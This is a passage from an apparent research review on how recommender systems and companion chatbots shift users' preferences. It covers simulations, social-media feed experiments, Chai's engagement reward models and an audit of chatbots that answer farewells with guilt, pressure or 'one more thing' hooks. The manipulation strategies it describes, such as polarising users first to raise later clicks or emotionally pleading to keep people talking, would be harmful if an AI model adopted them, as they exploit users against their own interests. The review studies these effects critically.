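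They trained a penalised recommender to maximise the sum of engagement under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. The table compares it with the two unpenalised recommenders (the entries don't add up exactly to the sums because of rounding).

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
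| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender scores 35% lower on the sum than the myopic one, which scores 40% lower than the penalised one. These percentages depend on giving the three columns equal weight. The long-horizon recommender scores highest on current engagement alone, and it falls behind the myopic one only when initial and natural preferences each count for at least about a third as much as current ones. The separate columns are more informative than the sum. Users of the long-horizon recommender ended up choosing items that had no net value by the preferences they started with.

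The penalised recommender's high score is less impressive than it looks, because the recommender was trained on the same sum used to rate it. It also received about 30% less current engagement than the unpenalised version, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would consider small.

In practice, a company would have to train and test its recommender on the learned network instead of the true users. The penalised recommender trained this way did almost as well, with a true score of 15.52. But the network estimated the score of the unpenalised, manipulative recommender at 7.17, about twice its true score of 3.36. Although the network ranked the two correctly, this overestimate could mislead a company that approved any recommender above a fixed score.

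### Planning ahead without being asked to

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that keeping a recommender myopic can fail to remove its incentive to change people. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive, for example by changing its users. The paper calls an incentive to do this "hidden" if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

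They tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step but reduces the next step's reward by a full point. A myopic agent should defect, even though always defecting averages −0.5 per step and always cooperating averages 0. Cooperating is like a recommender giving up a click now to make its reader more predictable later.

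Agents with ordinary myopic training defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for tuning learning algorithms. It runs several learners side by side and, at intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts the copies' settings. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. A learner that happens to cooperate benefits from its own earlier moves, so it scores well when the method compares learners, and the method copies it. Selection therefore favored the longer-term benefits of cooperation, even though each learner was still myopic.

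Some myopic agents cooperated even without this selection. In three of five runs, an agent trained by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it had usually just cooperated on the previous move too, which made scores a point higher. Its value estimates therefore credited the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

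Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. In the simulation, putting an article at the top of the page always increases the reader's interest in its topic, and readers use the service less if the top article does not interest them. Population-based training made the recommender better at predicting clicks and made readers' interests change faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, typically narrowing to a single type within a few hundred steps.

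A recommender can make its users easier to predict by changing their interests or by driving some of them away. A platform that tracks only the average interests of its current users would record much the same result in both cases.

To fix this, Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner between copies of the environment, so that a different learner would benefit from any influence. This almost eliminated the problem in the game but did not work well in the news recommender.

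### Polarise first, satisfy later

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender that adapts its influence to the individual. It recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a probability of clicking on articles from each source. A "strong left" user, for example, initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Whenever partisan users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a maximum probability of 75%. This rule is loosely based on a 2018 study which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

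For each source, the recommender's only inputs are how many articles it has shown and how many the user has clicked. Trained by Q-learning to maximise clicks over all 30 recommendations, it learned a three-phase strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what they clicked on. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists could not be polarised in this simulation, and the recommender gave them what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with users it had not been trained on.

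A rough calculation shows why this increases total clicks. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one reduces expected clicks by 0.3. If eight such articles raised the user's click probability from 40% to 75%, the recommender would lose 2.4 clicks on those articles and gain 0.35 × 15 = 5.25 over the last 15 recommendations.

The click counts serve as a very simple user model, and the recommender adjusts its behaviour to them. Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering to exclude accidental influence. A trained system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned from the same training if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

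Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained recommender with a much simpler one, which recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to whichever source has done best. The simple recommender performed about as well. They find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the polarising strategy even though a safer one would have done almost as well. But the result also supports the forum writer's suspicion that the gain from changing people may be small. The comparison is imperfect because the simple recommender also polarised people a little, since about three of its ten random recommendations came from the opposing side.

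In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) goes further by deliberately rewarding recommenders during training for shifting simulated users' political opinions.

### Changing people while knowing almost nothing about them

A recommender may not need a strategy at all. In a model by Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. A user's preference vector p and an item's vector q both have length one. After the user consumes the item, p becomes

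p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length one,

where η sets how easily the user is swayed. If p·q is positive, the user likes the item and moves towards it. If it is negative, the user moves away.

Suppose p is (0.6, 0.8), q is (1, 0) and η is 0.5. The user's liking for the item, p·q, starts at 0.60. If the recommender keeps showing the same item, the user's liking rises to 0.75, then 0.86, then 0.93. Dean and Morgenstern prove that it approaches 1 from any positive starting point. A recommender that aims for high ratings can therefore pick any item the user likes even slightly and repeat it forever. Its total shortfall from a perfect score never exceeds a fixed limit, however long it runs.

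The recommender only needs information on whether the user leans towards the item or away from it, which a few reactions can provide. If there are fewer items than users and everyone keeps getting the item nearest to their tastes, people who began with different preferences end up clustered around the same few items, an effect Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

They also show how a recommender could leave preferences roughly where they started. Suppose two items lie 30° on either side of a user's preferences. Showing only one of them would eventually pull the user all the way to it. Choosing between them at random with equal odds makes the pulls cancel out on average, so a user who becomes less impressionable over time settles close to the starting point. The user's average liking for the items is then about 0.87, whereas it would approach 1 if the recommender showed only one item.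 The method needs a varied enough set of items and a good estimate of the user's initial preferences. It is also designed to prevent any change, including changes the user would welcome.

### The users were invented

The main objection to all four simulations is that the researchers made up the rules by which users change.

| Simulation | Assumed effect on the user |
|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Seeing a topic at the top of the page increases interest in it |
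| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Seeing the opposing side strengthens attachment to one's own |
| Carroll and colleagues | Preferences drift towards whatever suits the expected feed |
| Dean and Morgenstern | Preferences move towards liked items and away from disliked ones |

These rules can contradict one another. If a left-wing reader keeps seeing right-wing articles, Krueger and colleagues' rule makes her more interested in right-wing news, while Kasirzadeh and Evans' rule makes her more interested in left-wing news. Dean and Morgenstern also cite evidence that people quickly tire of very similar content, which is the opposite of what they assume in their own model. Whether manipulating a user benefits the recommender, and how best to do it, depends on which rule is true.

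Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their set-up so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive, and that it will not do so in every real setting. Their forecasting method partly addresses this objection, because a platform could train the network on its own records instead of writing the rules by hand. The platform would still have to assume a choice formula, and it could not check the inferred preferences against true ones.

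The simulations show that ordinary learning algorithms can learn from clicks alone how to influence users, if doing so is rewarded. These algorithms were small; Carroll and colleagues trained each recommender on a laptop in under half an hour. In Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, population-based training increased the shift in users only among learners that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. This suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit such incentives.

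### How much preferences change in ordinary life

Recent survey data could replace some of these assumptions. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again two weeks later.

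Of 470 events that took place or were under way, 17.5% (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%) were followed by a large change, defined as a shift of at least three points in two to five of the six ratings. The figure depends heavily on the cut-off, rising to 45.7% at two points and falling to 6.6% at four.

Some of this movement is probably noise, because people do not always answer the same question the same way. Li and colleagues left cancelled and delayed plans out of the calculation, although these could have shown how much ratings move when the event does not happen. The sample is also unusual, since nearly all the participants were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

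The survey measured the effects of life events, not of recommenders, so it cannot show which of the four rules is right. Testing that would take an experiment that randomly varies people's feeds. But the survey gives a rough idea of how much preferences change for reasons other than recommenders, which Carroll and colleagues had to approximate with a random feed. Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulated users never change unless the recommender changes them. If real preferences often jump after a new job or a trip, a platform that compares its users before and after introducing a new recommender will find many shifts that the recommender did not cause.

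At each survey, participants also predicted their future ratings. Comparing these predictions with the later ratings would show how well people foresee changes in their tastes, which matters for any scheme that asks them to consent to such changes in advance.

Li and colleagues used the survey to build a test of whether chatbots detect changes in a user's preferences. Each question comes with six months of simulated conversation, in which the user may mention a life event without stating the new preference it led to. The chatbot must then pick the reply that suits the user's current preferences from five options. All 25 models in the main test chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. On a sample of 200 questions, the newer Gemini 4 Argon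 scored 63.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5%. Li and colleagues made the questions hard by keeping only those that five models had answered incorrectly without seeing the conversations.

A chatbot that does not detect when a preference has changed would be poor at steering that preference deliberately, because it could not tell whether it was succeeding. It could still change the preference by accident. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, repeatedly recommending something the user mildly likes is enough to change the user's preferences.

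## Field experiments on social media feeds

On a real platform, researchers can measure how a feed changes users instead of assuming it, by giving randomly chosen people a different feed and then asking everyone the same questions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. They worked without the company's help, using a setting that every user could change. The "For you" tab opened an algorithmic feed, which reordered posts and added some from accounts the user did not follow. The "Following" tab opened a chronological feed, which showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first.

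### Switching the algorithm on and off

The polling firm YouGov recruited US residents who used X at least several times a month. About three quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues assigned each person at random to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 people completed a survey, and 85% of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

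The design contains two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed. Among the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed. The last two columns of the table give the effects in percentage points.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched algorithm on | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
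|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Zelensky favourably | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The Republican priorities were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. The investigations were the criminal inquiries into Donald Trump. Volodymyr Zelensky is Ukraine's president. Only the effects of switching on are statistically significant.

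Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. A similar index of engagement with X rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off moved the political index by only 0.017 standard deviations, still in the conservative direction. This second estimate came from three times as many people, and its margin of error is small enough to rule out a 0.12 shift in the opposite direction.

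Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other. The shift in opinions came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

Only some of these political attitudes are preferences in the narrow sense. The policy priorities come closest, because participants ranked policy areas against one another. A judgement about the Trump investigations depends heavily on what a person believes prosecutors are doing. Even the ranking could change because of a new belief, for example that crime is rising, or because a week of posts about immigration had people thinking about it more.

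### The accounts people kept

To see how the algorithm changed the feed, Gauthier and colleagues paid some participants to run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each tab. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but 11.3% of the algorithmic one. Political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, while liberal posts, which were more common in both feeds, rose from 32.0% to 33.0%.

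People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists, while those who switched it off kept following the same kinds of accounts. Because the chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, someone who leaves the algorithmic feed still sees posts from the activists they followed while using it.

The extension made it possible to check this because it recorded both tabs, whichever one a person was using. After people had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points (60%) higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The size of the effect is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points) because only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, and most had not started on the chronological feed.

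The changed feed is therefore part of what persists. The opinions may also persist by themselves, and the experiment did not measure how much each contributes. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, and everyone answered the final survey while still on their assigned feed. The claim that the algorithm's effects outlast it is based on comparing two groups of people. A more direct test would put people on the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, return them to the chronological one, and have a random half unfollow the accounts they had added. If opinions drifted back only in that half, the accounts had been sustaining them.

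The two groups had also chosen their original feeds. People who began on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a degree and used X more for news. The results hardly changed when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such traits. However, they concede that people who choose a chronological feed may differ in ways a survey does not capture, such as wanting more control.

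The averages for the two groups fit the idea that exposure has an early, lasting effect. Among people who had used the algorithmic feed all along, 23.4% found the Trump investigations unacceptable and 41.0% did not view Zelensky favourably. Among people who had newly switched the algorithm on, the figures after seven weeks were 25.2% and 40.9%, close to those of the long-term users, whose views had little further to shift. Nobody had assigned the long-term users to their feed, so the match could be a coincidence.

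### Earlier experiments that found no effect

Before the X experiment, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms hardly affect political views. Much of it came from a project by academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users of both platforms from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Another experiment in the project removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months and also found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

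Both experiments took something away from people who had used the algorithm for years. Gauthier and colleagues found no political effect from doing the same on X, so the Meta results agree with that half of their findings. If an algorithm influences people mainly when they first use it, and the accounts they start following then keep supplying similar posts, removing the algorithm later will have little effect, even if its initial effect was large. Gauthier and colleagues add that experiments in which people left Facebook entirely, and so also lost the accounts they followed, did find some political effects. Leaving in 2018 reduced polarisation, and leaving before the 2020 election reduced support for Trump, although the latter result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

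This explanation fits a third Meta experiment less well. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) spent three months reducing how much 23,377 Facebook users saw from friends, Pages and groups that shared their political leaning. These sources supplied 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The ranking change applied even to friends and followed Pages, so following a source earlier did not fully protect its posts from being shown less. Still, none of eight measures of political attitudes changed.

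This null result has other possible explanations. Cutting like-minded content by a third still leaves a lot of it in place. Content about political and social issues also made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, whereas about half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political. And Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed an effect slightly smaller than the one on X.

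The 2020 experiments also coincided with temporary emergency changes that Facebook made to its algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. For part of the study, the baseline was therefore a version of the feed that restricted content more than usual.

The difference between switching on and switching off cannot explain the null results from YouTube-style experiments, because those experiments increased the slant of recommendations. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of the YouTube interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations. Two of the four took the same side as the video just watched in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version. Compared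 with the balanced version, the slanted version made liberals' choices 6 percentage points more liberal and conservatives' choices 12 points less liberal.

Participants' opinions mostly did not change. The three experiments of this type had about 2,500 people each, enough for Liu and colleagues to reliably detect a change of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1. They found two small shifts, of 0.03 and 0.05, both towards conservative views in the same experiment. A fourth experiment showed people a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos and also found no polarising effect. The survey questions could detect persuasion, since moderates' answers did differ depending on whether their first video was liberal or conservative.

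Length of exposure is a better explanation here. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, compared with seven weeks in the X experiment, and participants could not subscribe to a channel and return to it the next day. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months of viewing, or effects on a small number of vulnerable people.

All of these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people without changing what people post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, which compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one, points out that a ranking algorithm may also shape attitudes by rewarding certain kinds of posts, which leads people to write more of them. The treatment and control groups both read those posts, so comparing the two groups will miss this effect.

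### Re-ranking the posts themselves

If followed accounts keep supplying the same posts after the algorithm is gone, removing the posts should work better than removing the algorithm. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a test close to this, run on X in July and August 2024. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their algorithmic feed as it loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democratic norms, such as support for political violence, and the extension acted on posts that showed at least four.

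For a week, the researchers pushed these posts far down some participants' feeds, which cut their exposure by 91%. On a scale from 0 to 100, these participants' warmth towards the opposing party was then 2.1 degrees higher than in a control group. Other participants received extra hostile posts, and their warmth was 2.5 degrees lower than in a separate control group. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that almost reach zero. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

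In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, reducing habitual users' exposure to the posts most likely to cause hostility did change their attitudes. This supports the view that switching users from an algorithmic to a chronological feed fails to change attitudes because the influential posts still appear. It also shows that affective polarisation can change within a week, although it did not during Gauthier and colleagues' seven-week experiment. The likely reason for the difference is that Piccardi and colleagues targeted specific posts, whereas switching feeds changes the mix of every kind of post.

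Participants also answered short questions inside the feed. Those who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the final survey, so the effect on mood was temporary. The change in warmth did appear in the final survey. That survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same technique for six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. Five groups each received a different re-ranking. One re-ranking added posts from reliable news outlets, and another promoted posts that both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. Across all five, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and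 towards the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people cooled towards their own side.

The small effect persisted over the months in which the extension kept working. Stray and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a platform could leave such a ranking in place indefinitely. However, the last survey took place while the new rankings were still running, so the results don't show how much of the effect would remain after they stopped.

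### Moved choices and moved tastes

A feed can alter what people choose for as long as it runs without altering what they like. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, built a model of Netflix viewing that treats these as separate quantities. The appeal of a title to a viewer on a given day is

u = A·B + β + ε,

where A describes the viewer's current tastes, B describes the title, β is a bonus that applies only if the title appears among the recommendations, and ε is random. (The full model has separate bonuses for different parts of the home page.) The higher u is compared with the appeal of other titles and of watching nothing, the likelier the viewer is to choose that title.

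If a viewer can watch one documentary or nothing, and A·B for the documentary is −2, the model gives a 12% probability of watching it, using e^u/(1 + e^u) and leaving out the random part of u. If a place on the home page adds a bonus of 1.2, the probability rises to 31%. The recommendation more than doubles the chance of watching without changing the viewer's taste, so the probability falls back to 12% when the documentary leaves the home page.

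Zielnicki and colleagues fitted the model to the viewing of about two million US users. To test it, Netflix ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users, each of which saw more recommendations from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from others. The model's predictions of which titles would gain and lose viewers correlated at 0.86 with what happened. In simulations with the model, showing everyone the most popular titles reduced engagement by 12%, and going back to the kind of personalised system Netflix used a decade ago reduced it by 4%. Netflix did not try either change on real users.

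The experiment is good evidence that recommendations affect what people choose, but it did not test whether they change people's tastes. The model lets A change, because it recalculates a viewer's tastes from everything they have watched, including titles they watched only because Netflix recommended them. But a film can change this estimate either by changing the viewer's tastes or by revealing tastes the viewer already had. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating these two possibilities.

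The sleep-reminder campaign on the Chinese short-video platform shows how long a change in users' choices can last when a recommender learns from those choices. Luo and colleagues report that the platform stopped boosting the celebrity clips for a user once one had appeared in their feed. The campaign therefore altered at most about one in 400 of a day's recommendations, yet late-night use was still higher eight weeks later.

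If the clips revealed a neglected interest in celebrities, the effect should be largest for people whose interest the system had only partly detected. Luo and colleagues divided users into five groups by how much celebrity content the platform had recommended to them before the campaign. The share of such content rose by 1.7% in the middle group and did not rise in the group that had already received the most. They predicted this pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant, so it adds little support for their explanation.

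The recommender's estimate of each user kept the new behaviour going on the video platform, while on X this was partly due to the list of accounts that users had chosen to follow. In either case, a person whose taste had never changed could go on behaving differently, because the platform had stored the earlier choice and kept building on it. A chronological feed on X also contains the results of past recommendations, so it is a poor stand-in for the "natural" baseline that the simulations measured with a random recommender.

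### What X's algorithm was aiming at

The X experiment shows what happened when people switched on one company's algorithmic feed in one summer, but not which part of the algorithm's objective was responsible. The simplest explanation is engagement, since posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who commented on the experiment in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks that the algorithm promoted whatever attracted attention, which then happened to be conservative content, and that the change in opinions was a by-product. Earlier research supports this view, having found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 already favoured right-leaning content years before Elon Musk bought the company.

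But Gauthier and colleagues also say that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, and their data do not rule out that the platform deliberately favoured conservative posts. The algorithm showed both Democrats and Republicans more posts from activists on their own side, as a system that personalises for engagement would. It also raised the conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw from 5.4% to 9.3%. The platform may have intended this increase, or the algorithm may have produced it because people react to posts that annoy them.

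X had published source code for its recommendation system in March 2023, a few months before the experiment. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that audits since then have measured what the system amplifies without examining its internal components. A researcher who instructs a chatbot to argue for a policy knows which side it was told to take. To find out whether a feed favors one political side, someone would have to compare how the system ranked liberal and conservative posts that it predicted would be equally engaging.

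Stray and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that X's feed was not simply maximising time spent, at least in 2024. Their re-rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day, as one would expect from interfering with a system built to hold attention, but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes a day. Either X's algorithm was optimising for something besides time, or it was optimising for time imperfectly.

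Even if engagement was the whole objective, the experiment does not show whether the changes in users made them engage more, which Carroll and colleagues' argument depends on. People who switched the algorithm on used X more, but they also saw more popular posts, which would raise engagement without any change in the person. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show the same posts to people who had spent seven weeks on each feed and see which group clicked more.

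## Companion chatbots tuned to keep people talking

Companion chatbots are built for friendship, romance or entertainment rather than for work. Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Outsiders can only infer what X's feed was optimized for, but Chai has published its objective. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains how Chai tuned its chatbot so that people would talk for longer and come back more often.

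### Training on signs of engagement

Irvine and colleagues started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, small by today's standards. They trained it further on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then built a reward model, a smaller network that scores the chatbot's replies. They trained it on examples from 50 million partial conversations on the app, labelling each reply by what the user did next.

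They tried several labelling rules. Under the continuation rule, a reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send a set number of further messages, and two worked best. Under the retry rule, it counted if the user did not press the button that requests a different reply. Another rule used the star ratings that the app asked for on 5% of replies. From these labels, the reward model learned to estimate

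R = P(engaging | reply, conversation so far).

Each time a user sent a message, the chatbot generated four candidate replies, and the app sent the one with the highest reward-model score, R. Choosing replies this way left the chatbot itself unchanged. Irvine and colleagues regarded it as a first step towards reinforcement learning, which would train the chatbot to write high-scoring replies.

They tested the method on live users, comparing randomly chosen groups with and without a reward model. According to the abstract, the method increased average conversation length by up to 70%. A reward model trained on 12 million examples of the continuation rule increased it by 51%. In a longer test, they followed new users for thirty days and counted how many were active on the last day. The table gives the changes relative to no reward model.

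| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues give only relative changes, but if, for example, 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% gain would raise that to 13. Using a reward model trained on star ratings, an approval signal like the thumbs-up ratings behind a later ChatGPT update, lengthened conversations by less than 10%. About 84% of ratings were the maximum four stars, which left the reward model little to learn from.

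The retry rule barely lengthened conversations but brought back more people than the continuation rule. Users press retry when they dislike a reply, so much of the gain in retention may have come from giving people replies they already preferred. The continuation rule is more ambiguous because people keep writing when they are enjoying themselves, but also when they are annoyed, worried or too polite to stop.

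The system looked only a message or two ahead when choosing each reply, which makes it close to myopic. The company's testing covered a longer period. Irvine and colleagues ran the thirty-day test on reward models that had beaten the previous best on conversation length, then compared how many users each one kept. Krueger and colleagues' simulations showed that this kind of selection can favour long-term influence even when every learner is myopic.

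These tests measured how much people used the app, so they do not show whether Chai changed what its users prefer.

### Replies to a goodbye

Keeping people talking conflicts most plainly with what they want once they have said they are leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companion apps do at that moment. It first found that, across three sets of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones. A goodbye gives the company what De Freitas, in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), calls a "voluntary signal that you're about to leave the app".

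The researchers audited six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two people sorted the replies.

Chatbots replied to users' farewells with an emotionally manipulative appeal 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no such appeals.

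De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the appeals work. In the main experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five appeals taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short farewell exchange from a fictional app and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using it.

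| Reply to the farewell | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages sent | Intent to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
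| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined appeals. The neutral reply in the quitting experiment was "Okay. That's all for now".)

All five appeals kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The abstract's figure of a boost of up to 14 times comes from the promise of "one more thing", and it is so large partly because hardly anyone replied to the neutral message. In absolute terms, the promise added between three and four messages and about 80 seconds.

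The experiment cannot separate the effect of emotional manipulation from the effect of simply inviting a reply. It compared "I want to say one more thing," which practically requires an answer, with "Goodbye and take care," which closes the conversation. A friendly question, such as what the user was doing that evening, might also have kept people talking for a minute, but the experiment did not include a control of that kind.

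In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the "one more thing" message rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100, compared with about 51 for those who received the neutral goodbye. Both groups rated their enjoyment the same, so the extra engagement did not come from greater enjoyment. The effect was as large after a 5-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one, so it did not depend on people growing fond of the chatbot.

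The more forceful appeals worked partly by making people angry. Anger accounted for some of the additional messages and words but not for the additional time, which is consistent with users sending an angry reply and then leaving. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one reassured the pleading chatbot, "You have been more than enough." Chai's continuation rule would have labeled the chatbot's plea as engaging if the user sent two such messages.

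The more forceful messages, which used pleas, pressure or restraint, also made participants more inclined to quit the app. The "one more thing" message did not, even though participants recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Participants were only reporting what they would do with a hypothetical app, and real users may behave differently. But if the ratings are a fair guide, a company that tracked who left over the following month would drop the manipulative messages that users resent and keep the one they tolerate.

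Harvard Business School's AI Institute (2026) adds in a later summary that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep talking out of curiosity.

### Trained, scripted or imitated

Nobody outside the companies knows where the appeals came from. De Freitas and colleagues suggest they could have come from optimisation of the model, developers' instructions, or side effects of fine-tuning. Only optimisation would be evidence for the incentive step.

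Training could have produced these replies to farewells. Suppose a company applies Chai's continuation rule to all its conversations, including their last few lines. A polite reply to a farewell usually ends the conversation, so the rule labels it unengaging. Replies like "One more thing" drew 3.60 further messages on average, above the rule's threshold of two. A reward model trained on enough farewells should learn to prefer such replies, even if nobody at the company has thought about how the chatbot handles goodbyes.

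Developers may also have asked for such behaviour. Character.ai's account-deletion message, quoted by Neuroscience News, warns users that they will lose "the love we shared". The message is fixed interface text, so it is a product decision and involves no learning from user behaviour.

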